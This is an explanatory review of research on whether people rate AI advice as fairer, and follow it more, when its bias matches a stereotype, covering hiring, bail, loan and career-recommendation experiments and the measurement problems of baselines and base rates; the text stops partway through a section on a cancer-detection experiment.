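# How people judge and follow AI advice whose bias matches or contradicts stereotypes

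## What stereotype-congruent bias is and how responses to it are measured

AI advice is a recommendation, score or description from an AI system that a person may accept or override, such as a software-made shortlist for a recruiter or a computed risk score for a judge. The advice shows algorithmic bias when the system systematically treats social groups differently in ways that relevant differences between individuals do not explain. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether people respond differently to such bias when it matches a familiar stereotype than when it contradicts one.

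An AI system's bias is stereotype-congruent when it goes in the direction a stereotype would predict. Bias in the opposite direction is stereotype-incongruent, which some studies call counter-stereotypical or stereotype-challenging. For example, a common American stereotype links white people with high-status work and Black people with low-status work. Suppose an employer is hiring a computer systems analyst and a housekeeper. Two white and two Black applicants, all equally qualified, apply for each job, and an AI system recommends two of the four. For the analyst's job, regularly recommending the white applicants would be stereotype-congruent bias, and regularly recommending the Black applicants would be stereotype-incongruent. For the housekeeper's job, the congruent bias would be regularly recommending the Black applicants.

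| Job | AI favours the white applicants | AI favours the Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems analyst (high status) | Congruent | Incongruent |
| Housekeeper (low status) | Incongruent | Congruent |

Only a pattern over many recommendations is evidence of bias, because any single recommendation among four equal applicants has to put someone ahead.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this contrast in a résumé-screening experiment. Their most biased advice follows the table exactly. Their milder advice, which they label "congruent", copies the bias of real language models, which favoured white applicants for both kinds of job, so for low-status jobs it is incongruent by the definition above.

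### Which stereotype, where and when

The experiments use three concepts from social psychology: competence, warmth and status. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argued that people who meet a group want to know what it intends towards them and whether it can carry out that intention. Warmth is perceived good intent, and competence is perceived capability. People tend to see powerful, high-status groups as more competent than low-status groups, perhaps because they read a person's position as a sign of character or assume that people get what they deserve. Groups seem colder when they appear to compete with one's own.

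Many stereotypes mix favourable and unfavourable traits. According to Fiske and colleagues, Americans stereotype some groups, such as housewives and elderly people, as warm but not competent, and others, such as Asians and career women, as competent but not warm. Congruent bias can therefore be flattering, as when a system describes every woman as caring, whatever she is like. It can also benefit women if a system favours them for childcare jobs, because it helps them get those jobs.

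The mixture also makes the label "congruent" more certain for some groups than for others. When Wilson and colleagues asked their American participants about the competence of racial groups, participants rated white people as far more competent than Black and Hispanic people (average effect sizes of about 1.8 and 2.1, where 0.8 counts as large) but barely more competent than Asian people (0.1). A reaction-time test of unconscious associations showed a stronger link to high status for white people than for Asian people (0.4). Advice that favours a white applicant over an Asian one for the analyst's job is therefore congruent by the reaction-time test but hardly so by the competence ratings.

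Whether a bias is stereotype-congruent also depends on the date. Almost two thirds of the Americans in a 1946 poll saw a difference in intelligence between the sexes, and most thought men superior. By 2018 only about one in seven saw any difference, with 9% giving the advantage to women and 5% to men, according to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*. An AI system that scored men as more intelligent would have been stereotype-congruent in 1946 but would have matched very few people's stated views in 2018. Other gender stereotypes persisted. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) pooled 16 national polls of about 30,000 adults over those seven decades and found that men's perceived lead in agency (ambition, courage) did not change, while women's perceived lead in communion (affection, emotion) grew.

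A similar split appears across countries. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes surveys of 22 nations in 1995 and 40 in 2023. People everywhere saw men as more agentic and women as more communal, but beliefs about competence followed the share of women with college degrees. Results from an experiment on caring women and ambitious men should therefore apply fairly well across countries, though results from one on clever men might not.

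Local context matters even more for stereotypes of ethnic groups. Warmth and competence are dimensions that recur across cultures, but, as *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany* notes, the stereotypes of particular groups depend on who lives in a society and how the groups get on. Researchers therefore need to check what people in Berlin believe before applying the American table above to Turkish and German applicants there.

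The stereotypes here are cultural, so an individual recruiter may know one and still reject it or hold the opposite view. This is one reason to measure what people do before they see any advice.

### Four things that vary together

A system that favours white applicants for the analyst's job and one that favours Black applicants differ in which race they favour, as well as in whether their bias matches the stereotype. If people rated the first system as fairer, that would not by itself show that they see congruent bias as fairer.

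The systems also benefit different groups, which people may care about regardless of the job. Some object most to a system that helps the already privileged, others to any unequal treatment. The housekeeper's vacancy helps show whether people are responding to the stereotype or to which group benefits. They should judge the pro-white system the same way for both jobs if they care about the group, but reverse their judgment between jobs if they care about the stereotype.

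Researchers studying discrimination by humans drew this distinction well before the AI studies. O'Brien, Kinias and Major (2008), in *How status and stereotypes impact attributions to discrimination*, started from the finding that people see discrimination more readily when the victim has lower status than the perpetrator. They proposed a separate effect of stereotypes, in which people suspect discrimination more when someone is rejected in a field where others think poorly of that person's group. That would make congruent bias look less fair, because it resembles what people picture when they think of discrimination. Any effect of congruence on fairness ratings could therefore go in either direction.

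Some studies vary who benefits without naming a stereotype. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, told participants that an algorithm prioritised either historically marginalised or historically favoured groups among otherwise similar people, without naming the groups. This design cleanly tests the effect of who benefits, but it tests congruence with stereotypes only indirectly, because each participant had to imagine the groups and because favouring a marginalised group can fit a stereotype, as it does for the housekeeper's job.

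People may also see a disparity as accurate because it matches the base rate, which is how common a trait or outcome is, or is believed to be, in a group. Someone who thinks good analysts are more common among white applicants may regard a pro-white system as accurate, even after an experimenter says that these particular applicants are equal.

A belief of this sort can affect fairness ratings even when no stereotype is involved. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical background, about cancer-detection models for patients of "Race A" and "Race B", labels chosen to avoid real-world associations. Participants tended to give the highest fairness ratings to a model that was less accurate for one race when they had learned that models built separately for each race showed the same gap. Outside the laboratory,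 the stereotype and the believed base rate nearly always occur together, so a study that uses real groups has to measure or manipulate the belief.

Participants' own group membership can also make their responses hard to interpret. A white participant who approves of a pro-white system may be responding to the stereotype or to the fact that the system favours people like themselves. This problem is worse when most participants are white, as about 70% were in the résumé-screening experiment. Group membership does not always affect judgments, though. Lima and colleagues found that non-white participants rated a bail algorithm that prioritised marginalised groups as fairer than white participants did, but they found no such racial difference for a hiring algorithm, where opinions differed by political leaning instead.

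### Fairness ratings, choices and later beliefs

Researchers measure three outcomes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system or its output is, as distinct from how the system scores on a statistical measure of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people's view of a risk assessment depends on whether a human or an algorithm made it, even when both have the same accuracy and bias. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair. It is also weak evidence of what the rater would do with the advice.

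Choices are what people do with the advice they are given. Someone may think a system is unfair and follow it anyway, because they are in a hurry or assume the software has detected something they missed. They may also fail to connect their opinion of the system with the advice they are following. A fairness rating usually concerns a pattern that the experimenter has described, whereas a recruiter at work sees one recommendation at a time and may never notice the pattern. In the résumé-screening experiment, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices towards some of them.

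Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype of the person being judged, so people would accept stereotype-congruent bias but reject some incongruent bias. Automation bias means deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, whether or not its advice matches a stereotype, so people would accept both kinds of bias.

Later beliefs are what people think about the groups after the advice is removed. Choices made with the advice are also a poor guide to these beliefs. One recruiter can copy a recommendation to save time without changing their opinions, while another can override every recommendation yet remember that the system kept putting white applicants first. To measure a change in belief, an experimenter has to remove the advice and test people again, ideally after a delay, because choices made with the advice measure only compliance.

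### The baseline problem

A simple test of selective adherence is to give some people congruent advice and others incongruent advice, then compare how far each set of people ends up in the direction of its advice. But people may have a baseline bias, a lean towards or against a group that they show before they receive any advice, and this can distort the comparison.

Call the baseline bias *b*. For the analyst's job it is the gap, in percentage points, between how often people pick a white applicant and how often they pick a Black one without advice. Call the shift that advice causes *s*, and suppose it is the same size whichever way the advice points. Then people's choices show:

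- under congruent advice, *b* + *s*
- under incongruent advice, *b* − *s*

With *b* = 10 and *s* = 30, the results are 40 and −20. The advice moved people by 30 points in both cases, but anyone who compares the sizes of the results will wrongly conclude that congruent bias had twice the effect.

Counting how often people agree with the advice does not solve this problem. If every choice is between one white and one Black applicant, a gap of 40 means that people pick the white applicant 70 times in 100, so they agree with congruent advice 70% of the time. A gap of −20 means that they pick the Black applicant 60 times in 100, so they agree with incongruent advice 60% of the time. The agreement rates differ by ten points even though the influence is equal.

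The propagation ratio has the same weakness. It divides the bias in a user's choices made with advice by the bias in the advice. In the example, if the advice always favours one group, its bias is 100 and the ratios are 0.40 for congruent advice and 0.20 for incongruent advice. More generally, for advice with a bias of size *a*, the ratios are (*b* + *s*)/*a* and (*s* − *b*)/*a*. They differ by 2*b*/*a* even when both kinds of advice have the same influence. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) use a ratio of this kind for the first-impressions experiments in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. They measure baseline bias before giving any advice but do not subtract it when they calculate the ratio.

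If a study has only the two advised conditions, no analysis can separate people's existing lean from their responses to congruent and incongruent advice, because there are three unknowns and only two measurements. For example, results of 40 and −20 could come from people who lean by 10 and move by 30 in response to either kind of advice, which would mean no selective adherence. The same results could come from people who have no lean but move by 40 for congruent advice and by 20 for incongruent advice, which would mean a great deal of selective adherence.

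The missing measurement comes from a no-advice condition, in which people make the same kind of choice on their own. Subtracting its result, 10, from 40 and −20 gives shifts of 30 and −30. Neutral advice, which recommends both groups equally, is not a safe substitute because it may itself pull people towards parity. If it reduced the lean in the example to zero, subtracting zero would leave 40 and −20 unchanged, and the effects would still falsely appear asymmetric. Wilson and colleagues included both conditions, and participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates in each, so the baseline problem is small in their data.

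Subtracting the no-advice gap works less well when people already lean strongly one way. If they pick the white applicant 95 times in 100 without advice, the gap is 90 points. Congruent advice can widen it by at most 10 points, while incongruent advice can move it by up to 190 in the other direction. Congruent advice would therefore seem to have little effect however persuasive it was, and researchers could see why only by checking the no-advice condition.

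## How fair people say biased AI is

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether people call an AI system fairer when its bias fits a stereotype. In a direct test, participants would rate the fairness of a system that is biased between real, named groups. Researchers would vary only whether the bias matches or contradicts a stereotype about those groups, and would offer no excuse for it. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. In some, participants rated fairness, but researchers compared a neutral system only with systems biased in a familiar direction, such as towards men. In another, researchers varied which side benefited but did not name the groups. Others involved named groups and familiar stereotypes, but participants said which recommendations they would accept or which disparities they wanted investigated, rather than how fair the system was.

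People who read a plain description of a biased system mostly call it unfair, whichever side it favours. There is weaker evidence that they judge bias less harshly when it matches stereotypes, and most of it comes from studies that did not collect fairness ratings.

### Bias towards the privileged or the marginalised

The bail and hiring experiments by Lima and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of who benefits. About half of their 1,193 participants, all US residents, read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview. The rest read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Everyone learned that the algorithm was trained on past human decisions.

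Each participant read only one description of an algorithm. The researchers said that it prioritised marginalised groups, prioritised favoured groups, or treated similar people alike, or they said nothing about groups. The paper calls the first kind "affirmative" and the second "discriminatory", but the descriptions used neither word.

Participants rated how fair it was that the algorithm made recommendations, from 0 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). They rated the even-handed algorithm fairest in both experiments. The table shows how many points lower they rated the others.

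| What people read about the algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about groups | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| It prioritises marginalised groups (affirmative) | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| It prioritises favoured groups (discriminatory) | 2.11 | 2.24 |

In hiring, people rated the affirmative algorithm 0.9 points above the discriminatory one. In bail, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Lima and colleagues suggest this may be because job applicants compete with each other, so people may see a reason to give some of them priority, whereas releasing one defendant takes nothing away from another.

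In the bail scenario, people who read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups rated its fairness about halfway between the ratings for the even-handed algorithm and the discriminatory one. They knew that it had learned from past human decisions, and many may have guessed that it had picked up bias from them.

These results count against the idea that bias seems fairer when it matches a stereotype, provided that favouring an already favoured group matches one, as it probably did for most participants. When asked which groups they thought of as marginalised, 82% named racial minorities, and American stereotypes associate Black people with crime and low-status work. An algorithm that released white defendants more readily would fit those stereotypes.

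The affirmative algorithm is an imperfect stand-in for incongruent bias, however, because its description calls the groups "historically discriminated against", which may lead readers to see the priority as a remedy. A hiring system that favoured women for engineering jobs because of a quirk in its training data would also show incongruent bias, but without that justification. People might therefore rate it as less fair than the affirmative algorithm, or they might rate it as fairer, because some Americans object to affirmative action on principle and the affirmative algorithm's description resembles it.

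Lima and colleagues tried to strengthen the justification by having about a third of participants first read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups and that the effects persist. In the bail experiment, these paragraphs lowered people's opinion of bail decisions in general by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, so readers evidently took them in. But ratings of the algorithms did not change reliably in either experiment, so the paragraphs had no detectable effect beyond that of the short phrase. The effect of the phrase itself is unknown because every description of the affirmative algorithm contained it.

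These experiments are also limited because participants never saw the algorithm recommend anyone. They read a sentence saying that it favoured people who were already favoured, which is close to a definition of discrimination, and they had nothing to lose by calling that unfair. The researchers warn that some people may have given the answer that seemed respectable.

### Who is judging

Fairness ratings also differed between white and non-white participants. For the affirmative algorithm, the gap was 0.8 points in the bail experiment but only 0.3 in the hiring experiment, where it was not statistically significant. Non-white participants rated the discriminatory algorithm slightly less fair than white participants did in both experiments, but those differences could be due to chance.

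Some of this disagreement may have arisen because participants read the same description but pictured the algorithm helping different groups. In the bail experiment, white participants' odds of naming racial minorities as marginalised were about half those of other participants of the same gender and with similar politics.

In hiring, ratings divided by politics. On the researchers' fitted lines, the most conservative participants rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about equally fair, while the most liberal rated the affirmative one about 1.5 points higher. The paper's abstract reports that liberals viewed affirmative algorithms as positively as even-handed ones, but that does not hold for the fairness question. On the fitted lines, the most liberal participants rated the even-handed algorithm more than a point higher than the affirmative one.

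The participants' gender made little difference. The only sign of an effect was that men rated the even-handed hiring algorithm 0.65 points fairer than other participants did. On its own, this could be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and found no overall interaction with gender. But two experiments on bank loans found something similar.

Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, expected women to judge an algorithm that favours men more harshly than men would, because women would lose by it. In the first experiment, 594 people imagined applying for a large loan from a bank that used an algorithm. They saw what percentage of each group had received a loan by mistake, meaning that they could not pay it back:

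- For the unbiased algorithm, the figures were 8.3% of men and 8.4% of women.
- For the algorithm favouring men, they were 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women.
- For the algorithm favouring married people, they were 10.8% of married people and 6.2% of single people.

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "This algorithm disadvantages certain groups" from 1 to 7, so higher ratings mean they judged the algorithm less fair. The second experiment, with 394 men and women, dropped the algorithm favouring married people and widened the gap between men and women to 12.8% versus 4.2%.

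| Average rating (higher = more discriminatory) | No bias | Favours men | Favours married people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, men | 4.49 | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Experiment 1, women | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.47 |
| Experiment 2, men | 4.20 | 5.24 | not included |
| Experiment 2, women | 4.65 | 5.28 | not included |

Women saw the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory than men did, but were no harsher than men on the algorithm that favoured men. In the first experiment, women rated these two algorithms almost identically and thought the one favouring married people was the least fair.

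Utz suggests that women may assume algorithms often discriminate against them. If so, figures showing a bias towards men would only confirm what they suspected, while a bias towards married people would be new to them. Familiar bias would then attract less criticism than unfamiliar bias because people expected it, not because they approved of the stereotype behind it.

The evidence for this reading is thin. Many participants misunderstood the percentages. Of those who saw the figures favouring men, 47% correctly said the algorithm favoured men and 29% thought it favoured women. The mistake is easy to make, because a loan that someone cannot repay does not seem like a favour. Among the women who answered correctly, the algorithm favouring married people still had the worst average (5.69, against 5.17 for the one favouring men), but the difference was no longer reliable. In the second experiment,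 where the gap was larger and easier to read, women did rate the algorithm favouring men as clearly more discriminatory than the unbiased one.

Neither experiment included an algorithm that favoured women, so neither compares bias that matches a stereotype with bias that contradicts it. The algorithm favouring married people also differs from the one favouring men in more than how familiar its bias is. Marriage is partly a choice, and people may think couples are better placed to repay a loan.

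People did not always object to using an algorithm they considered discriminatory. Utz also asked whether it was acceptable for the algorithm to make loan decisions. Across all participants, acceptability ratings barely depended on whether the algorithm was biased. Among women who had understood the figures in the first experiment, the algorithm favouring married people was rated the most discriminatory but also the most acceptable (4.00 out of 7, against 3.37 for the one favouring men). Only 26 women in that comparison had seen the algorithm favouring married people, so the result needs repeating.

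Utz's participants only imagined applying for a loan, which may be why they showed so little self-interest. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people acted as loan applicants. One version put them in fictional red and blue groups. Another used their own gender, with an AI model that approved men more readily, and told them that their bonus depended on how much money they ended up with. Everyone actually received the same $3.30, so that women would not earn less. Participants whom the AI model disadvantaged rated it as less fair. But people can also resent losing under a red-and-blue rule, which involves no stereotype, so their low ratings are not evidence about whether matching a stereotype affects perceived fairness.

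### Agreement with one's own decisions

In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) had participants work with an AI instead of reading a description of its bias. They asked 140 people to act as bank employees deciding who was eligible for credit, and another 140 to act as parole officers predicting who would reoffend within two years. Each person judged ten profiles, five of which were of men. For each profile, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

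In the credit task, each participant worked with an AI that approved either 40% of the men and 40% of the women, or 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Both AIs were right 80% of the time. At the end, participants rated their AI's fairness on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to unfair, neutral and fair.

The researchers wanted to know whether an AI seems fairer to people whose own gender bias resembles its bias. Let *A*ₘ and *A*𝓌 be the shares of men and women that the AI approves, and *H*ₘ and *H*𝓌 the shares that the participant approves before seeing its recommendations. The paper uses two measures of resemblance, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

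- acceptance-rate alignment = 1 − ½(|*A*ₘ − *H*ₘ| + |*A*𝓌 − *H*𝓌|)
- parity alignment = 1 − ½|(*A*ₘ − *A*𝓌) − (*H*ₘ − *H*𝓌)|

Acceptance-rate alignment predicted higher fairness ratings in both tasks. An increase of 0.1 multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 in the credit task and 2.8 in the parole task. Parity alignment predicted higher ratings only in the parole task, where an increase of 0.1 multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Showing some participants which features the AI relied on most made no reliable difference to their ratings.

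Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people see an AI as fair when its gender bias matches their own. The acceptance-rate measure weakens the evidence for this because it mixes gender bias with general leniency. For example, a participant might approve 80% of the men and 80% of the women while working with the AI that approves 40% of each. Neither has a gender bias, so their parity alignment is a perfect 1, but their acceptance-rate alignment is only 0.6 because the participant approves twice as many people.

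The researchers put both measures into the same regression. With parity alignment held constant, the acceptance-rate result mostly reflects agreement about how many people to approve. Parity alignment is the better measure of shared gender bias, but it had no detectable effect in the credit task. The simplest explanation for much of the pattern is that people think an AI is fair when it agrees with them, whether or not gender is involved.

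The parole result for parity alignment is more relevant, but the evidence for it is also limited. Almost 80% of participants in that task called the AI fair, so the estimate depends on the small number who did not. Each participant's own bias is also hard to measure, because each judged only five men and five women, and changing one decision shifts the measured bias by 20 percentage points. In the credit task, the applicants also differed in occupation, education and working hours, so someone who approved more men may have thought those particular men were better qualified.

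If people do rate an AI as fairer when it shares their bias, people with opposite biases will disagree about whether the same system is fair. Bias that matches a stereotype would then be rated fairer overall than bias that contradicts it only where most people lean towards the stereotype themselves. It isn't clear that most participants in the credit task did, since their own biases formed a rough bell curve from always favouring one gender to always favouring the other. Because the credit AI was either neutral or favoured men, the experiment could not test how participants who leaned towards women would have rated an AI that did the same.

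### What people accept for themselves

When an AI gives career advice, it may be stereotyping the person who is judging it. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two versions of a system that suggests college majors based on what a person likes on Facebook. The gender-aware version based each person's suggestions on the majors that people of the same gender had chosen.

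The debiased version was an attempt to take gender out. The system represents each user's interests as a list of numbers, or vector, *p*. The researchers averaged the vectors of all female users and of all male users, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of gender. Calling that direction *v*, with its length set to 1, they then removed from each user's vector the part that pointed along it:

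*p*′ = *p* − (*p* · *v*)*v*

The resulting vector, *p*′, keeps the user's other interests. The gender-aware version suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version suggested computer science about equally often to men and women.

The researchers randomly assigned most of the 202 students, all from one US university, to either the gender-aware or the debiased version. Each student received three suggested majors and said whether they would consider each one for their future. A yes scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0.5 and a no scored 0. The gender-aware version averaged 0.372 and the debiased version 0.279, a statistically reliable difference. Students who used the gender-aware version were also slightly more eager to use such a system again (3.47 against 3.20 out of 5), though that difference could be due to chance.

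The students also said whether they thought women or men dominated each suggested major. Acceptance averaged 0.364 when they thought their own gender dominated, 0.23 when they thought the other did, and 0.342 when they did not know or did not identify as male or female. Students therefore mainly avoided majors they associated with the other gender, and were not much drawn to those they associated with their own.

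Almost all the students disapproved of stereotyping in principle. Only 5.5% disagreed with the statement that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable. The students still preferred advice that followed stereotypes, and their answers about the statement did not predict which suggestions they accepted.

However, they may have made these choices without believing the stereotypes. A woman might turn down mechanical engineering because she expects discrimination in the job, even if she thinks women make excellent engineers. Wang and colleagues point out that even an unbiased person may conform to a social norm to avoid being at a disadvantage.

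The comparison between the two versions also mixes debiasing with another change, because the debiased version dropped the terms that made popular majors more likely to come up. Students may have accepted fewer of its suggestions partly because the majors were obscure, rather than because they were unstereotypical. Neither version predicted people's actual choices well, with both scoring 0.005 or less for their top three suggestions on a scale where 1 is perfect. 82% of the students had already settled on a major, so they had little reason to accept any suggestion.

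No student saw both versions, and the researchers did not ask whether either was fair.

Ratings of search results show a weaker tendency of the same kind. In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022), people rated relevant results that fitted a gender stereotype as slightly more relevant for five of six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

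### Objections to stereotypes and to surprises

People's explanations help show why some object to bias that matches stereotypes and others don't. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such explanations for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, a study of which AI biases people most want investigated. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, play characters of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters for each group. Each character chose between two everyday actions, such as filling in a census form online or on paper. The researchers searched hundreds of situations and found 506 in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

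They then showed 500 US adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases. For each pair, participants picked which case should have priority in a review of AI bias, making 8,010 choices in all. The cases are not advice about real individuals, but personal AI agents already buy things and arrange travel for people, and an agent that made assumptions about its user's group could produce the same disparities.

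The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 participants. Many participants treated the characters' choices as claims about real groups, even though they had been told the cases were simulations. Their reactions depended on whether they thought group identity was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether they expected the difference. The table gives the number of explanations of each kind.

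| | The difference matches expectations | The difference contradicts expectations, or the person had none |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity is not a legitimate reason | Stereotyping: 40 | Arbitrary: 27 |
| Group identity is a legitimate reason | Realistic: 28 | Distortion: 51 |

Participants tended to set aside differences they found realistic and flag all the others. They could therefore either flag a difference that matched their expectations or set it aside. They gave 68 explanations about differences they expected, complaining of stereotyping in 40 and finding the difference realistic in 28. One participant worried that a case played into stereotypes about women's "mechanical intuition", while another could understand why non-binary people would rather pay at the petrol pump than go inside.

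Participants complained even more often about violated expectations. In the 51 explanations classed as distortion, they accepted that the groups might differ but did not believe the difference they were shown. An exaggerated stereotype can be as hard to believe as a reversed one, so these complaints were not necessarily objections to incongruent bias. One participant doubted that liberals would order through an app 100% of the time, objecting to the uniformity of the group's choices rather than the direction of the difference. Participants also gave higher priority to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice.

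People used a stereotype as the standard in only 22 of the 451 explanations, which are the clearest examples of people excusing congruent bias or condemning incongruent bias. In 13 of these, eight people defended a difference by appealing to a stereotype, as when a participant wrote that men are "normally more handsoff" with children. In the other nine, seven people rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. For example, when male characters called their children's caregivers more often than female characters did, a participant objected that the numbers seemed "really off" because women are more attentive to children's needs.

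Tolerance also varied with the kind of group. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their explanations about race, but in only 7% of those about gender and 5% of those about politics. They also gave gender cases the lowest priority. One gender case, in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306, and one participant called it "believable". People may therefore accept a stereotype about gender when they would object to one about race, so results for one kind of group may not apply to another.

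Priority is only a rough guide to perceived fairness. Participants had to choose one case from each pair even if they thought both or neither were unfair, and someone could rank a biased medical decision above a biased lunch order only because health matters more. Different people given the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The written explanations covered 102 of the 306 cases, and some may be reasons people thought of after choosing.

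Alexander and colleagues found 31 cases that participants interpreted in directly opposite ways. In one, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that the AI had made women seem scared of anyone at the door. Another wrote that "it definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren.

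## Why a bias that fits a stereotype can seem fair

A biased recommendation that fits a stereotype may seem fair because people check it less carefully than a surprising one. They may also believe that it reflects a real difference between groups, or simply be used to seeing those groups in those positions. Some may assume that a machine cannot be prejudiced. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who will accept biased advice and what would change their minds. However, there is also a good case that bias matching a stereotype looks less fair than any other kind, because people have learned to watch for it.

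### Confirmation

People usually need less evidence to accept something they already believe than to reject it. Suppose a recruiter expects the white applicants for an analyst job to be stronger. When the AI recommends one of them, nothing seems wrong and the recruiter accepts the recommendation. When it recommends a Black applicant, the recruiter rereads the résumés for something the AI missed, and often finds it, because few résumés are flawless.

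Rechecking surprising recommendations more often than expected ones can produce biased decisions even if the AI is unbiased. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations in favour of white applicants and 100 in favour of Black applicants, with 10 mistakes in each hundred. A recruiter who is surprised by the recommendations in favour of Black applicants rechecks 60% of them, but only 20% of those in favour of white applicants, and corrects every mistake they find. On average, 8 mistakes in favour of white applicants remain, but only 4 in favour of Black applicants.

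If bias that fits a stereotype seems fair because people examine the recommendations less closely, they are failing to notice the bias rather than approving of it. The effect should then shrink when people have to examine every recommendation equally closely, and reverse for a recruiter who expects Black applicants to be stronger.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, found some signs that a bias can seem fair when it fits a stereotype. They asked 260 people to choose the best candidates for two jobs with the help of an algorithm that scored each applicant. Participants could edit the scores, and some saw scores biased against ethnic-minority applicants. About 60% of those participants said, when asked directly, that they had not noticed the bias. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it, while people who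 relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice it.

Participants changed more of the biased algorithm's scores than of the unbiased one's, which fits this explanation less well because it suggests they did not accept congruent advice without question. Those with negative attitudes may also have noticed the low scores and thought them deserved. The experiment cannot show whether people would have checked incongruent scores more closely, because no version of the algorithm favoured the minority applicants. A comparison of algorithmic and human advice in Dutch schools addresses selective adherence more directly.

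A deeper problem for the confirmation account is that people can become more confident in congruent advice without weighing it any differently. Suppose the recruiter thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the white applicant is the better of two, which is odds of 2 to 1. The AI picks the better applicant 80% of the time, so its advice should multiply the odds in favour of whoever it recommends by four:

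- If it recommends the white applicant, the odds that this is the right choice are 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, or 89%.
- If it recommends the Black applicant, the odds that this is the right choice are ½ × 4 = 2 to 1, or 67%.

A recruiter can give AI advice the same weight whether it fits or contradicts a stereotype, yet be more confident in the advice that fits, only because of what they already believed. So higher acceptance of advice that fits a stereotype doesn't prove confirmation bias. Better evidence would be that people spend less time checking such advice, or that it changes their minds more than it should.

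### Believed base rates

The recruiter's starting belief may come from what they think the base rates are. If they think a larger share of white applicants are qualified, an AI that favors white applicants seems fair to them because it appears to measure a real difference correctly, while an AI with the opposite bias seems to be malfunctioning.

Part of this reasoning is sound, because equal treatment can produce unequal results. For example, an employer might test 100 applicants from each of two groups and interview everyone who scores at least 70. Half of group A is qualified for the job, compared with 30% of group B. The test works equally well for both groups, because 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in each group reach 70.

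| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 5 | 7 |
| Total selected | 45 | 31 |

The employer selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B, although a qualified person has the same 80% chance of being selected in either group. Of the people selected, 89% are qualified in group A and 77% in group B. When groups differ in their underlying rates, common measures of fairness can differ between them even if a system applies the same standard to everyone. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

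Suppose the employer learns about the qualification rates and starts to require a higher score from group B. Only 18 of the group's 30 qualified applicants now pass, along with 4 unqualified ones, so the number who pass falls from 31 to 22. Six qualified people lose interviews they would have gotten if they were in group A.

The difference in qualifications explains the original gap of 14 percentage points between the groups, but not the 9 points that the higher bar adds. Someone who sees only the totals, 45 and 22, and correctly believes that group B is less often qualified may attribute the whole gap to qualifications and miss the unequal treatment.

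The employer might reply that, because the test is imperfect, a pass is weaker evidence of ability in group B (77% against 89%). A higher bar for group B does make the applicants selected from it more likely to be qualified, but it disadvantages qualified people in the group because others in it are unqualified. The reply also fails completely when two applicants are known to be equally qualified, as in the résumé-screening experiment, because the group's average then adds no information about either one.

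US law makes a related distinction. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* explains that antidiscrimination laws generally address both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Setting a higher bar for group B is disparate treatment because it treats people differently based on their group. The single threshold could only be disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it.

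A base rate can itself also be misleading. Tong and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In its data, police had rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. This gap might reflect a difference in behaviour, but it might also reflect where police patrol and which crimes they detect. An AI that accurately reproduces the gap in arrests may therefore still misjudge how often each group reoffends.

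#### Testing whether people accept a gap they think is real

The cancer-detection experiment by Tong and colleagues isolates one part of this explanation. Each of its 28 questions combined two facts about patients of Race A and Race B: how accurate a model was when engineers trained it on each race separately (seven versions), and how much training data there was for each race (four versions).

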